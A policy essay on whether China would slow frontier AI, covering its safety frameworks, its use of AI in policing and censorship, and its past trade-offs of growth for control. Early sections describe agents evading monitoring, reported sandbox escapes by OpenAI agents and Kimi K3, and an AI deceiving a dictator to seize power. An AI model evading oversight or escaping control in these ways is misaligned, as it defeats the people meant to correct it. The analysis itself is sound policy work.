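Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its records, and the agent starts deleting the files of patients who share a name. Monitoring software detects an unusual number of deletions. An administrator pauses the agent, removes its permission to delete anything, and restores the lost files from a backup. The hospital has dealt with a small loss of control without anyone having to slow the training of a model.

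Version 3.0 of the framework includes a much more detailed scheme for agents, which OhmyNews compares to how a company manages its staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its job requires. A person has to approve high-risk actions. When operators retire an agent, they cancel its credentials and remove any processes it left running.

These measures should work well against an agent that makes mistakes, but less well against one that tries to avoid them, for example by spreading its deletions over several weeks or keeping a copy of its credentials. Human approval also becomes less useful as agents get faster. An employee who has to approve 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each, and will probably start approving them without reading them.

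On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior regulator at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), evade safety limits and attack real systems outside them. CNA reports two recent cases of this kind. In July escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

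Wang's warning points to a gap in China's rules. A laboratory can run a model in a sandbox long before releasing it to the public, and the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research and internal use. If a model escaped at that stage, rules that apply at public release would come too late. A regulator who took the danger seriously would therefore want some authority inside laboratories, which the CAC has not needed to enforce its content rules.

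China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could provide some of that authority. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to CNA. A strict standard could slow laboratories' work a little, but only if it covers agents used only inside companies, not just products on sale, because developers increasingly use such internal agents to write code and run experiments.

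### Could any of these measures stop a training run?

One proposal in Version 1.0 comes fairly close to regulating the frontier. TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and requiring safeguards throughout their lives, including during research and development. The CAC's existing filing requirement depends instead on a service's influence on public opinion. TC260 did not specify the threshold, however, and registering a model does not limit it. The proposal would matter mainly because knowing who was training the largest models would make it easier for the government to restrict them later.

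TC260 said in version 1.0 that providers should reserve the right to "take corrective measures or terminate services early" if they detect misuse. Providers should also report safety incidents to the authorities, and developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. These measures all concern products already in use, and version 1.0 has no clause that halts training.

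In version 2.0, TC260 recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for use in "extreme situations". A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when some measurement passes a limit, while one-click control lets a person do it. Either could stop a misbehaving AI system without preventing the laboratory from training its successor.

Tsinghua CISS's English text of Version 2.0 also says developers "will be required" to test regularly whether a model poses a risk of loss of control. The Chinese text next to it says only that developers test regularly, with no word for a requirement. Neither text gives a pass mark or a consequence for failing.

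A regulator could use the five levels of risk to ban the training of any system likely to reach the top level. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. However, a developer may not know the last two during training, and TC260 leaves it to the regulators of each industry to adapt the scheme.

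The authorities would need a different kind of rule to halt training. For example, they might order a laboratory to stop if a partly trained model copied itself to another machine, and to wait until outside experts had found out why. None of TC260's recommendations described here is a rule of this kind.

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and backup systems that tolerate failures. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The article shows that someone at the school can discuss an AI catastrophe in print, but it is a student's proposal, not official policy.

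### What Chinese scientists recommend

Much of the official language about extreme risk resembles what scientists had already written. In a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun of Peking University and their co-authors discussed an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people. They argued that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Gao's opinion carries unusual weight because, as of 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

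Three prominent Chinese scholars, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, joined Western colleagues in a similar warning in *Science*. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI among the possible results of rapid progress.

These scientists agree that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but they do not all want to slow it down. Huang signed the 2023 open letter from Tegmark's institute, which asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he preferred to speed up work on defences. He said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp when they could build a stronger shield. Logogram adds that the Beijing Academy of AI, which Huang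 chairs, has produced little safety research.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks that AI safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the 45-degree law, because equal progress on both would appear on a graph as a line at that angle. When safety falls behind, a laboratory can restore the balance by slowing its capability work or by doing more safety research. Zhou has chosen to do more safety research, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

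Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, doubts that AI can be both highly intelligent and fully under human control. He argues that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so it cannot obey people completely. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, meaning that nobody could reliably control what neural networks do. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem. His argument is still awkward for the official position, because if he is right, Xi's demand for permanent human control limits how intelligent AI can become.

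Chinese scientists cannot speak completely freely. Logogram expects them to avoid contradicting the Party's settled positions. They have more room to speak where the leadership has not made up its mind. Logogram also thinks some may talk about safety to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. No prominent scientists are calling for China to slow down. This could be because few of them want it to, or because those who do think it unwise to say so while the government is promoting AI in every industry.

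### Fear of AI, Party control or diplomacy?

Sheehan argued in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks had started among China's leading scientists and was gaining some influence in its top policy circles. Changes since then mostly support him. TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle, and Xi has spoken about human control. In a commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, the law scholar Hong Yanqing welcomed version 2.0 for bringing existential risks into policy.

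Tse goes further, saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". But priorities can make a large practical difference. Two officials might both think that AI could escape control within ten years, and one might want to stop training while the other ranked the problem below chips and jobs. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions.

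A more sceptical interpretation is that "human control" means control by the Party. OhmyNews makes a version of this argument, contrasting an American fear that AI will escape from people with a Chinese fear that it will escape from the order of state and society. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory gives this view some support by listing the Party's usual concerns alongside human survival. Jiang reports that Wang wrote on the CAC's website that version 2.0 aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

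The two fears overlap. Sheehan and Singer write that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, so a leader who cared only about the Party would still want to prevent it. But an AI can be outside the Party's control while still under human control, for example when a dissident runs an open-weight model on a laptop.

China's treatment of open-weight models is therefore a useful test, but neither fear explains it very well. The Party cannot easily supervise a model that anyone can download, and nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. TC260 acknowledged in version 2.0 that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another, which would not stop the criminals. So far, the authorities seem to have decided that the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open models are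 worth the risk.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later, and earlier parts of the framework had already led to Chinese standards. Most of the scientists' remarks that Logogram collected were also in Chinese, often at events with all-Chinese audiences. Some evidence might suggest that the talk about loss of control is meant for foreigners. TC260 has published its framework in English as well as Chinese, and Guo cited version 3.0 when foreign governments and companies were arguing about AI safety. But officials can use a sincere policy for diplomacy, so Guo's statement does not prove that the concern is insincere.

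Chinese institutions' tests would be better evidence than officials' statements. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute close to MIIT, published a safety benchmark that tested, among other things, whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* says that a year later its quarterly update reported only on hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. One would expect this if extreme risks were a low priority. But in July 2025 CAICT helped release voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies that for the first time included preventing frontier AI risks, as ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports.

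The mandatory agent standard should provide a clearer test of what officials fear. If they mainly fear AI itself, they would want developers to check whether an agent evades monitoring or resists shutdown, and to keep it out of use until it passes. They would also have reason to apply similar checks to AI used by the army and the police, since those systems could escape control too. If they mainly fear losing political control, they would concentrate on registering agents, identifying their users and giving the authorities access to records, and would see less need to restrict the state's own systems. If their concern is mostly diplomatic, the standard might stay in draft for years, or come into force without anyone checking that companies obey it.

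## How does AI help the Party to rule?

The police, courts and censors who keep the Party in power use AI. If it makes their work much easier, concern for Party rule gives the leadership a reason to want more of it, and so to oppose slowing it.

### Protests and facial recognition

The best statistical evidence that AI helps the Party comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines whether police use of facial recognition suppresses unrest in China, and whether police contracts help the companies that supply the technology.

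They combined records of unrest, government purchases and innovation. They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and the police or other public security bodies. To measure innovation, they counted the new software these firms registered with MIIT.

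Police in China's prefectures (areas usually centred on one city) bought more facial recognition AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

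The police buy facial recognition where people protest, so a simple comparison of cities could make it look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to help predict unrest. An algorithm combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and found the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The police cannot choose the weather, so the economists could compare how much unrest occurred in places with more and less police AI when conditions favoured it.

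An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of weather conducive to unrest by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring eight extra incidents to a group of cities, it would bring about six extra incidents with that much more AI. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras had no clear effect on their own. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run cities having both more AI and fewer protests.

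The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest calculation, the 95 per cent range runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Weather alone predicts unrest only weakly, so the method relies on days when people were already protesting elsewhere. Censors may also have hidden some events. But Beraja and colleagues argue that the authorities generally leave reports of local unrest alone, and their results were similar for protests, demands and threats.

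Police contracts also benefited the companies. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring revenue and can also give firms access to large amounts of data. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, which is the opposite of the political replacement effect.

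Beraja and colleagues use "frontier innovation" to mean new products in an advanced field, most of them small improvements. They did not study larger general-purpose models, and could not tell whether the growth of facial recognition drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. They also do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Their data end before ChatGPT appeared, so they offer no direct evidence about language models. Police contracts probably matter less to the companies that build language models. A facial-recognition firm needs pictures of faces, which the police have in large numbers, whereas a chatbot developer can train its models on text from the internet and sell its product to the public.

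The data also end before the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose COVID lockdowns. Years of police spending on surveillance had not prevented the protests, but the surveillance did help the police to find protesters afterwards. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authorities traced even people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police before, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

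### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

Chinese leaders want officials to use newer forms of AI too. European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, a commentary on the Politburo's November 2025 session on the internet, says the leadership has overcome its earlier hesitation and wants officials to use AI in everything from agriculture to the courts.

It is harder to establish how much progress they have made. The fullest account is by Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank set up to advise the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the research. The account's evidence varies a great deal in quality.

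| Use | What they report | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases in Shanghai | The "206 System" advises on arrest, detention and bail, using more than 50 factors | Two academics with inside access, using data from 2018 to 2021 |
| Online censorship | AI does much of the work, but companies still hire human reviewers | Company documents and about 100 job advertisements from 2025 |
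| City surveillance | Hangzhou added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", which pools data from across the city | The city's announcement in February 2025 |
| Prisons | Fujian province is using DeepSeek to profile prisoners and predict their behaviour | The prison authority's own statement |
| Crowd monitoring | A town in Shanghai ordered software that raises an alarm when crowds gather | A 2023 procurement document |
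| Opinion monitoring | Software from a company called Eefung makes it over ten times faster to write reports on public opinion | The company's marketing |

The 206 System is the best documented of these uses, and it relies little on recent advances in AI. The company iFlytek built it, and Shanghai launched it in 2019. The two academics found that prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy.

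Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models, which they began training on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023. They added DeepSeek in March 2025. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send a form to a superior. Such a system could help the Party control its own officials as well as the public, because a prosecutor who wants to be lenient, whether out of mercy or for a bribe, has to leave a record.

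Official announcements are weaker evidence. Many local police forces said in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, when the company had just become a source of national pride and ambitious officials would have wanted to look up to date. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles, but conventional software can do at least some of that. A procurement document shows that someone wanted a system and was ready to pay for it, but not that it worked. Ryan and colleagues themselves think the use of generative AI in city surveillance is at a fairly early stage.

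Censorship in China is partly automated. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell moderation software to smaller companies, which have to police their own users. The software screens text, images and video and can delete a banned post within seconds. Human reviewers handle satire, coded language and subjects that have only just become sensitive. Job advertisements for reviewers ask for "political acumen", and most offer only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about US$420 to US$840). Many reviewers also help to automate their own work by reporting the software's mistakes to its engineers.

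The Party also wants to monitor opinion in languages that commercial models handle badly. Ryan and colleagues found that the government was developing, and in some cases testing, models that analyse opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The state pays for these models because companies have little reason to build them for so few customers.

Fergus Ryan, who led the study, later made a stronger claim in a CIVICUS interview, which takes its title from his words, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). The quotation describes what he thinks the state is trying to do, not how well the effort works or how capable a model it requires.

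### Could AI mislead the Party's leaders?

Every government needs to know whether its policies are working. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties complain when policies fail. People in an autocracy have good reason to keep quiet, so machine learning looks like a way for rulers to learn what the public thinks without allowing open debate. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that relying on it may be a trap.

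In their view, the ruler's beliefs influence what the system looks for and how officials interpret the results. Suppose the police train a model on arrest records to find likely dissidents. It will flag the kinds of people the police already arrest, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Similarly, if censorship software automatically deletes every complaint about a corrupt mayor, Beijing may not hear about him until people protest in the streets. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people there can see some of the harm and object to it.

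Farrell and colleagues support this mostly with cases in which officials, not algorithms, misled their superiors. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities in Wuhan punished a doctor who raised the alarm, and failed to use a reporting system that China had built for such outbreaks. In Xi's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city flats to improve the figures. These cases show that Chinese leaders receive bad information, but not that AI makes the problem worse. AI might even help, for example by flagging a county whose hospital records did not match its official death toll.

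The closest case involving software comes from Xinjiang, where early versions of a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly classified some people as high risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police had orders to follow the system without question. This fits the theory's account of how errors survive. But the errors harmed the Uyghurs whom the police detained, and there is little sign that the Party was weakened.

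*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, describes another difficulty. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is too low, the police harass innocent people and create resentment, but if it is too high, they miss real threats. The paper says this trade-off leads to cycles of tightening and sudden loosening, and gives China as an example.

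Police who use AI to find protest organisers may have to choose between missing many of them and flagging many innocent people. In a hypothetical city of 10 million, 1,000 people are planning to organise protests. A sensitive system catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, so the police get 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter system wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, or about 1,000 people, but misses 500 organisers.

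A more capable model might reduce both kinds of error, which would give the police a reason to want faster progress. But no model can find what is not in the data, and someone who will join a protest next month because of a factory fire next week has not yet done anything suspicious.

None of this gives the Party much reason to slow training. The distortions come from frightened citizens, dishonest officials and biased records, and a model from 2025 can reproduce them as easily as a later one. Leaders who worried about being misled could commission more surveys or delete fewer complaints, though leaders who were already being misled might not know it.

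### Could an AI capture a dictator?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a different argument, about power more than information. Farrell and colleagues list him among those who think AI favours tyranny because it lets rulers concentrate data and power. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari adds that this concentration is also a weakness. An AI trying to take over a dictatorship might only need to manipulate one suspicious ruler, whereas in a democracy it would have to deal with courts, legislatures, newspapers and many other centres of power.

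Harari's historical model is Sejanus, who commanded the guard under the Roman emperor Tiberius and gained power by controlling what the emperor heard. Harari imagines a security algorithm that warns a leader that his defence minister is plotting a coup and asks for permission to kill the minister. If the leader trusts the algorithm, it can have anyone removed, but if he doesn't, he may die in a real coup.

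Harari's argument is a thought experiment supported by an analogy with a human courtier. No AI is known to have captured a government, and the argument requires a system that has aims of its own and can deceive the people around the leader. Still, one of the first steps is visible in Shanghai and Xinjiang, where officials have to justify disagreeing with the software or are not allowed to disagree at all.

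Harari's argument is more relevant to a slowdown than the feedback argument, because the danger grows as AI gets better at persuasion and planning. It also applies to a Party that controls everyone else, since the threat comes from one of its own tools. However, a leader could respond by keeping AI out of decisions about senior officials, or by checking its warnings with people who do not use it. He would have a reason to slow training only if he thought these precautions would fail or his subordinates would secretly ignore them.

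### Do these uses need frontier models?

AI's usefulness for policing is an argument against slowing training only if the police need more capable models than they already have. For most of the uses above, they do not seem to. Facial recognition was in wide use before the current boom in language models, and the results in *AI-tocracy* come entirely from that older technology.

Language models can already sort files, summarise reports and screen posts. DeepSeek-R1 was among China's best models when it appeared in January 2025, and developers around the world have since released much stronger ones. If new training were limited, the police in Hangzhou could keep running R1, connect it to more databases and adapt it to their work. Because R1 is an open-weight model, they could do this even if DeepSeek went out of business.

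The main obstacles to better surveillance often lie outside the AI model. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities find it at least as hard to combine data from different departments and places as to collect it. A more capable model might help match badly kept records, but it could not make one department share its files with another.

The state would not need a frontier model to monitor minority languages either. Suppose it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese, with as much Uyghur and Tibetan as it could find. At six operations per parameter for each token, training would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 4 per cent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in China's draft export controls. If a joint slowdown used the same threshold, the state could build this model without breaking the agreement.

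Better models would still be useful for some tasks, such as censoring satire. Ryan and colleagues expect future advances to reduce the need for human reviewers, but reviewers are cheap. If China had 100,000 reviewers (an invented figure) earning 4,500 yuan a month (the middle of the usual range), replacing them all would save 5.4 billion yuan a year, or about US$760 million. That is a small sum for the Chinese state, and much of it would go to private companies.

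The effect on surveillance also depends on the type of slowdown. Using a language model to read every message on a large platform takes a lot of computing power. If an agreement limited training runs but not the supply of chips, companies could use some of the chips freed from training to run existing models, and surveillance might expand. If the agreement limited the supply of chips, the police and censors would have to compete for them with everyone else.

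The Party's opponents could use better AI too. A future foreign model might be able to rewrite a forbidden article in many ways that Chinese censorship software would not recognise. If China slowed down alone, its censors would gradually fall behind. A joint slowdown would reduce this risk, because their opponents' tools would also improve more slowly.

This affects the third condition for a joint slowdown, that the help China gives up is worth less than the danger it avoids. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the joint slowdown was better for China because it totalled 7 points of risk, including 3 for lost benefits, while racing totalled 8. If 1 of those 3 points was for help with policing that existing models could provide, the joint slowdown's total would fall to 6, and Beijing could accept any chance of American cheating below one in three, instead of one in six. But if frontier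 models would improve policing so much that the lost benefits came to 5 points, the joint slowdown would total 9 and racing would be better.

An AI that could run a police operation by itself, from finding the organisers of a protest to sending machines to arrest them, might be worth that much to the Party. Every ruler depends on police officers and soldiers who could refuse an order. Today's AI only reduces the number the Party needs, while this system would make the Party much less dependent on their loyalty. Ryan and colleagues describe nothing close to this. Leaders who wanted such a system would have a strong reason to oppose any limit on training, even a joint one. But they would also have to trust it more than they trust their own officers, and it would be much harder to control than a camera that recognises faces.

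## When has the Party given up growth for control?

If the Party puts control ahead of growth, its past conduct should show it. Between 2020 and 2022 it accepted some very large losses.

### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

In November 2020 Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, was about to hold the world's largest stock market listing. Regulators made Ant cancel it 48 hours before trading was due to begin. In *Agility Over Stability*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2021) notes that many Western news outlets explained this as punishment for a speech by Ma criticising Chinese financial regulation. Zhang thinks the campaign that followed had much broader causes.

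Over the next two years regulators made Ant put its financial businesses into a holding company and open its payments app to competitors. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July the central bank announced a fine of 7.12 billion yuan, less than Ant had earned in a single quarter (Chen and Liu, 2023, *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*).

In April 2021, the market regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer affiliated with Ant, for making merchants deal exclusively with it. The fine was 18.228 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021).

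The case against the ride-hailing company Didi had more to do with national security. Didi had listed in New York, reportedly after officials warned it to wait, and the CAC opened a cybersecurity review on 2 July 2021. A year later the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, more than 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue according to RTHK (2022). The CAC's explanation, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), lists offences such as collecting 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers. The CAC also accused Didi of handling data in ways that seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret.

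The three fines total about US$5 billion, far less than investors lost. Five large internet companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, lost about US$1.1 trillion in market value between November 2020 and July 2023, according to Inquirer Business' *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023). Their shares fell by 40 to 71 per cent.

That figure overstates what the Party knowingly gave up. Most of the loss came from investors who no longer knew what the government would allow, and officials may not have foreseen how badly investors would react. Lockdowns, the war in Ukraine and rising American interest rates also pushed share prices down. The figure also measures share prices, not output, and China's economy still grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021, the campaign's busiest year.

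Control was only one motive for the campaign. Officials also spoke of monopoly, data security and financial risk, while Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a drive to reduce inequality. Zhang describes how the government pressed the companies to charge small merchants less and treat drivers and couriers better. It also steered the companies away from foreign stock markets and towards cutting-edge technology. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a later interview with The Strategist, Zhang adds that state bodies took "golden shares", small stakes that give them a say in content moderation and other decisions. Investors shifted towards "hard tech", fields such as chips and advanced manufacturing. So although the campaign hurt online shopping and payments, the Party expected it to help China compete with the United States.

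### The ban on for-profit tutoring

In July 2021 the government banned companies from tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects for profit. The industry had been worth about US$100 billion, and its three largest companies employed more than 170,000 people, according to the Taipei Times (2024). One of them, New Oriental, dismissed 60,000 staff. Sixth Tone reported that the company's market value fell by 90 per cent in 2021 and that it began selling farm produce to survive.

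*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the wider damage by comparing cities with more and fewer school-age children, since the ban should have hurt tutoring most where there were most pupils. For every 10,000 extra children, a city lost about 50 more education-related job openings a month. If China had 150 million school-age children, that rate would imply 750,000 lost openings a month, or three million in four months, close to the paper's national total. That total counts openings rather than filled jobs, and the method assumes that a city without children would have lost none. Providers of sports and arts lessons also shrank, even though the government was encouraging them, partly because their owners often had tutoring businesses too.

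The stated aims were to make education more affordable, widen access and reduce pupils' workload, according to the New Zealand Embassy in Beijing's *China launches education industry reforms* (2021). The ban followed earlier limits on what private companies could teach, including a 2019 ban on foreign curricula in compulsory education. The Carnegie Endowment treats it as proof that the Party would accept short-term economic costs for the sake of ideological control. But it can be explained at least as well as a social policy, meant to please parents who were spending heavily to keep up with each other.

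### The retreat

The platform campaign began to end when the economy weakened. In the first half of March 2022, an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong fell by 24 per cent, according to Asia Society's *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground*. On 16 March a State Council committee under Vice-Premier Liu He told regulators to finish their work on the large platforms as soon as possible. Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022) reports that it also asked officials to be prudent about any policy that might shrink the economy. Alibaba's shares rose by 27 per cent in response, according to The China Project's *Has Beijing signaled an ease to the tech crackdown?*

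The authorities first signalled a retreat 16 months after the Ant listing collapsed. The Politburo repeated the message in April 2022, and the remaining cases ended with fines in July 2023. But the authorities kept most of the control they had gained. Chen and Liu quote the economist Martin Chorzempa, who called the outcome "the permanent installation of a much higher regulatory barrier".

The government retreated more slowly and quietly on tutoring, and never announced that it had changed its mind. Officials published a list of approved companies in 2023 and clarified in February 2024 what they would allow. In August 2024 the State Council included education services in a plan to boost consumption. Industry figures told Reuters, whose report the Taipei Times carried, that policymakers now tacitly accepted the industry's growth because they needed jobs for young people. The ban had not fully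 worked, since some schools sold mathematics lessons as "logical thinking" and richer families hired tutors to come to their homes.

### Cryptocurrency and COVID-19

Beijing has kept its ban on cryptocurrency business, which the central bank reaffirmed in November 2025. In May 2021 Liu He's committee promised to crack down on Bitcoin trading and mining, in which computers compete to earn new coins by solving puzzles. In September the central bank and nine other agencies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about 46 per cent in April to almost nothing in July, then recovered to about a fifth by January 2022 as miners operated in secret. Officials objected to the financial risk and the waste of electricity, and cryptocurrency also lets people move money abroad without permission.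 The crackdown on mining is the closest China has come to banning a kind of large-scale computing, and it shows that the state can shut down most of an industry's data centres within weeks, though some operators will evade the ban.

Zero-Covid was much more expensive. From 2020 the Party tried to eliminate every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and in 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. China's economy grew by 3.1 per cent that year, against a target of 5.5 per cent. The shortfall was roughly 2.8 trillion yuan (about US$400 billion), although a property slump caused part of it. Xi defended the policy at the Party congress in October. Protests broke out in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions with little preparation. Officials counted nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in the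 next five weeks, while a study in JAMA Network Open estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died in December and January.

Zero-Covid is the strongest of these cases for expecting the Party to slow AI. The leadership accepted losses across the whole economy to prevent what it saw as a catastrophe, even as other countries reopened. At its April 2022 meeting, the Politburo sought to wrap up the platform campaign but told officials to persist with zero-Covid, as CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022) shows in translation. Weak growth was therefore enough to end the platform campaign but not zero-Covid.

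However, to slow AI, leaders would have to accept the economic cost at the start, to avoid a disaster that nobody has yet seen. Under zero-Covid, the Party could count infections every day, and at first the policy seemed to protect the economy. China grew by 2.3 per cent in 2020, when most large economies shrank. By the time the costs became severe, Xi had staked his reputation on the policy. Even while enforcing zero-Covid, the Politburo asked officials in April 2022 to keep priority industries running and to speed up technological self-reliance.

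### What the Party did with the internet

The Party has had more time to decide what to do about the internet than about any of these. China fully connected to the internet in 1994, and the leadership promoted it while building a system to filter it. The authorities blocked YouTube, Twitter and Facebook in 2009. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010 and redirected users to Hong Kong. The Party kept online shopping, mobile payments, messaging and video, mostly run by Chinese companies that would delete forbidden posts.

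The filter cost less growth than one might expect. Zhang observes that it protected Alibaba and Tencent from foreign competitors, and that by 2020 China accounted for more than half of the world's online retail sales. Censorship made work harder for researchers and exporters who needed foreign websites, but the companies that came to dominate the Chinese internet grew under it.

When a Chinese service caused trouble, officials usually had it fixed rather than closing it. In April 2018 they temporarily removed the news app Toutiao from app stores because its algorithm was recommending content they considered inappropriate. They made its owner, ByteDance, add human oversight to bring the content into line with socialist values (Zhang 2024, *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). ByteDance later became one of the world's most valuable private companies.

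After deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most internet access in the region for about ten months. This shows that the Party will switch off a useful technology if it believes its hold on a place is at stake. But Xinjiang produced only a small share of China's output, and the authorities restored the connection once they felt secure.

The Chinese authorities have treated foreign chatbots much as they treated foreign websites. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and they later made Apple remove about a hundred similar apps from its Chinese store. This gave Chinese developers a protected market, and Kendra Schaefer expected Beijing to handle AGI in roughly the same way.

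### How AI policy has moved with the economy

The Carnegie Endowment's July 2025 study divides China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods and finds that Beijing tightens its rules when it feels strong and loosens them when it feels weak.

| Period | Economy | How China saw its position in AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Still catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
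| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | The platform campaign and the first binding rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT appeared and Washington restricted chips | Softer rules and more influence for economic planners |
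| From early 2025 | Still weak | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek | Mixed |

In the third period, Beijing softened the 2023 rules on generative AI and delayed its plans for a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the new approach "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a play on a common Party phrase.

The Carnegie Endowment says that Beijing's choices were easy to guess until 2025 because the economy and technological confidence moved together. The first of its four periods fits this less well. The economy was growing steadily before 2020, but the rules were light because leaders thought China had to catch up. This suggests that China's position in the technology may matter more than growth, although four periods are too few to separate their effects. If position does matter more, Beijing is most likely to accept limits on AI when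 it thinks China is level with the United States, and least likely when an American laboratory has just pulled ahead.

Content rules do not closely follow the economic cycle. The CAC issued its deepfake rules in November 2022, when the economy was in serious trouble. Even the softened measures on generative AI required services to uphold socialist values. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may also have become less worried about chatbots because each answer goes to a single user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If so, the Party gave up little control when it relaxed the measures.

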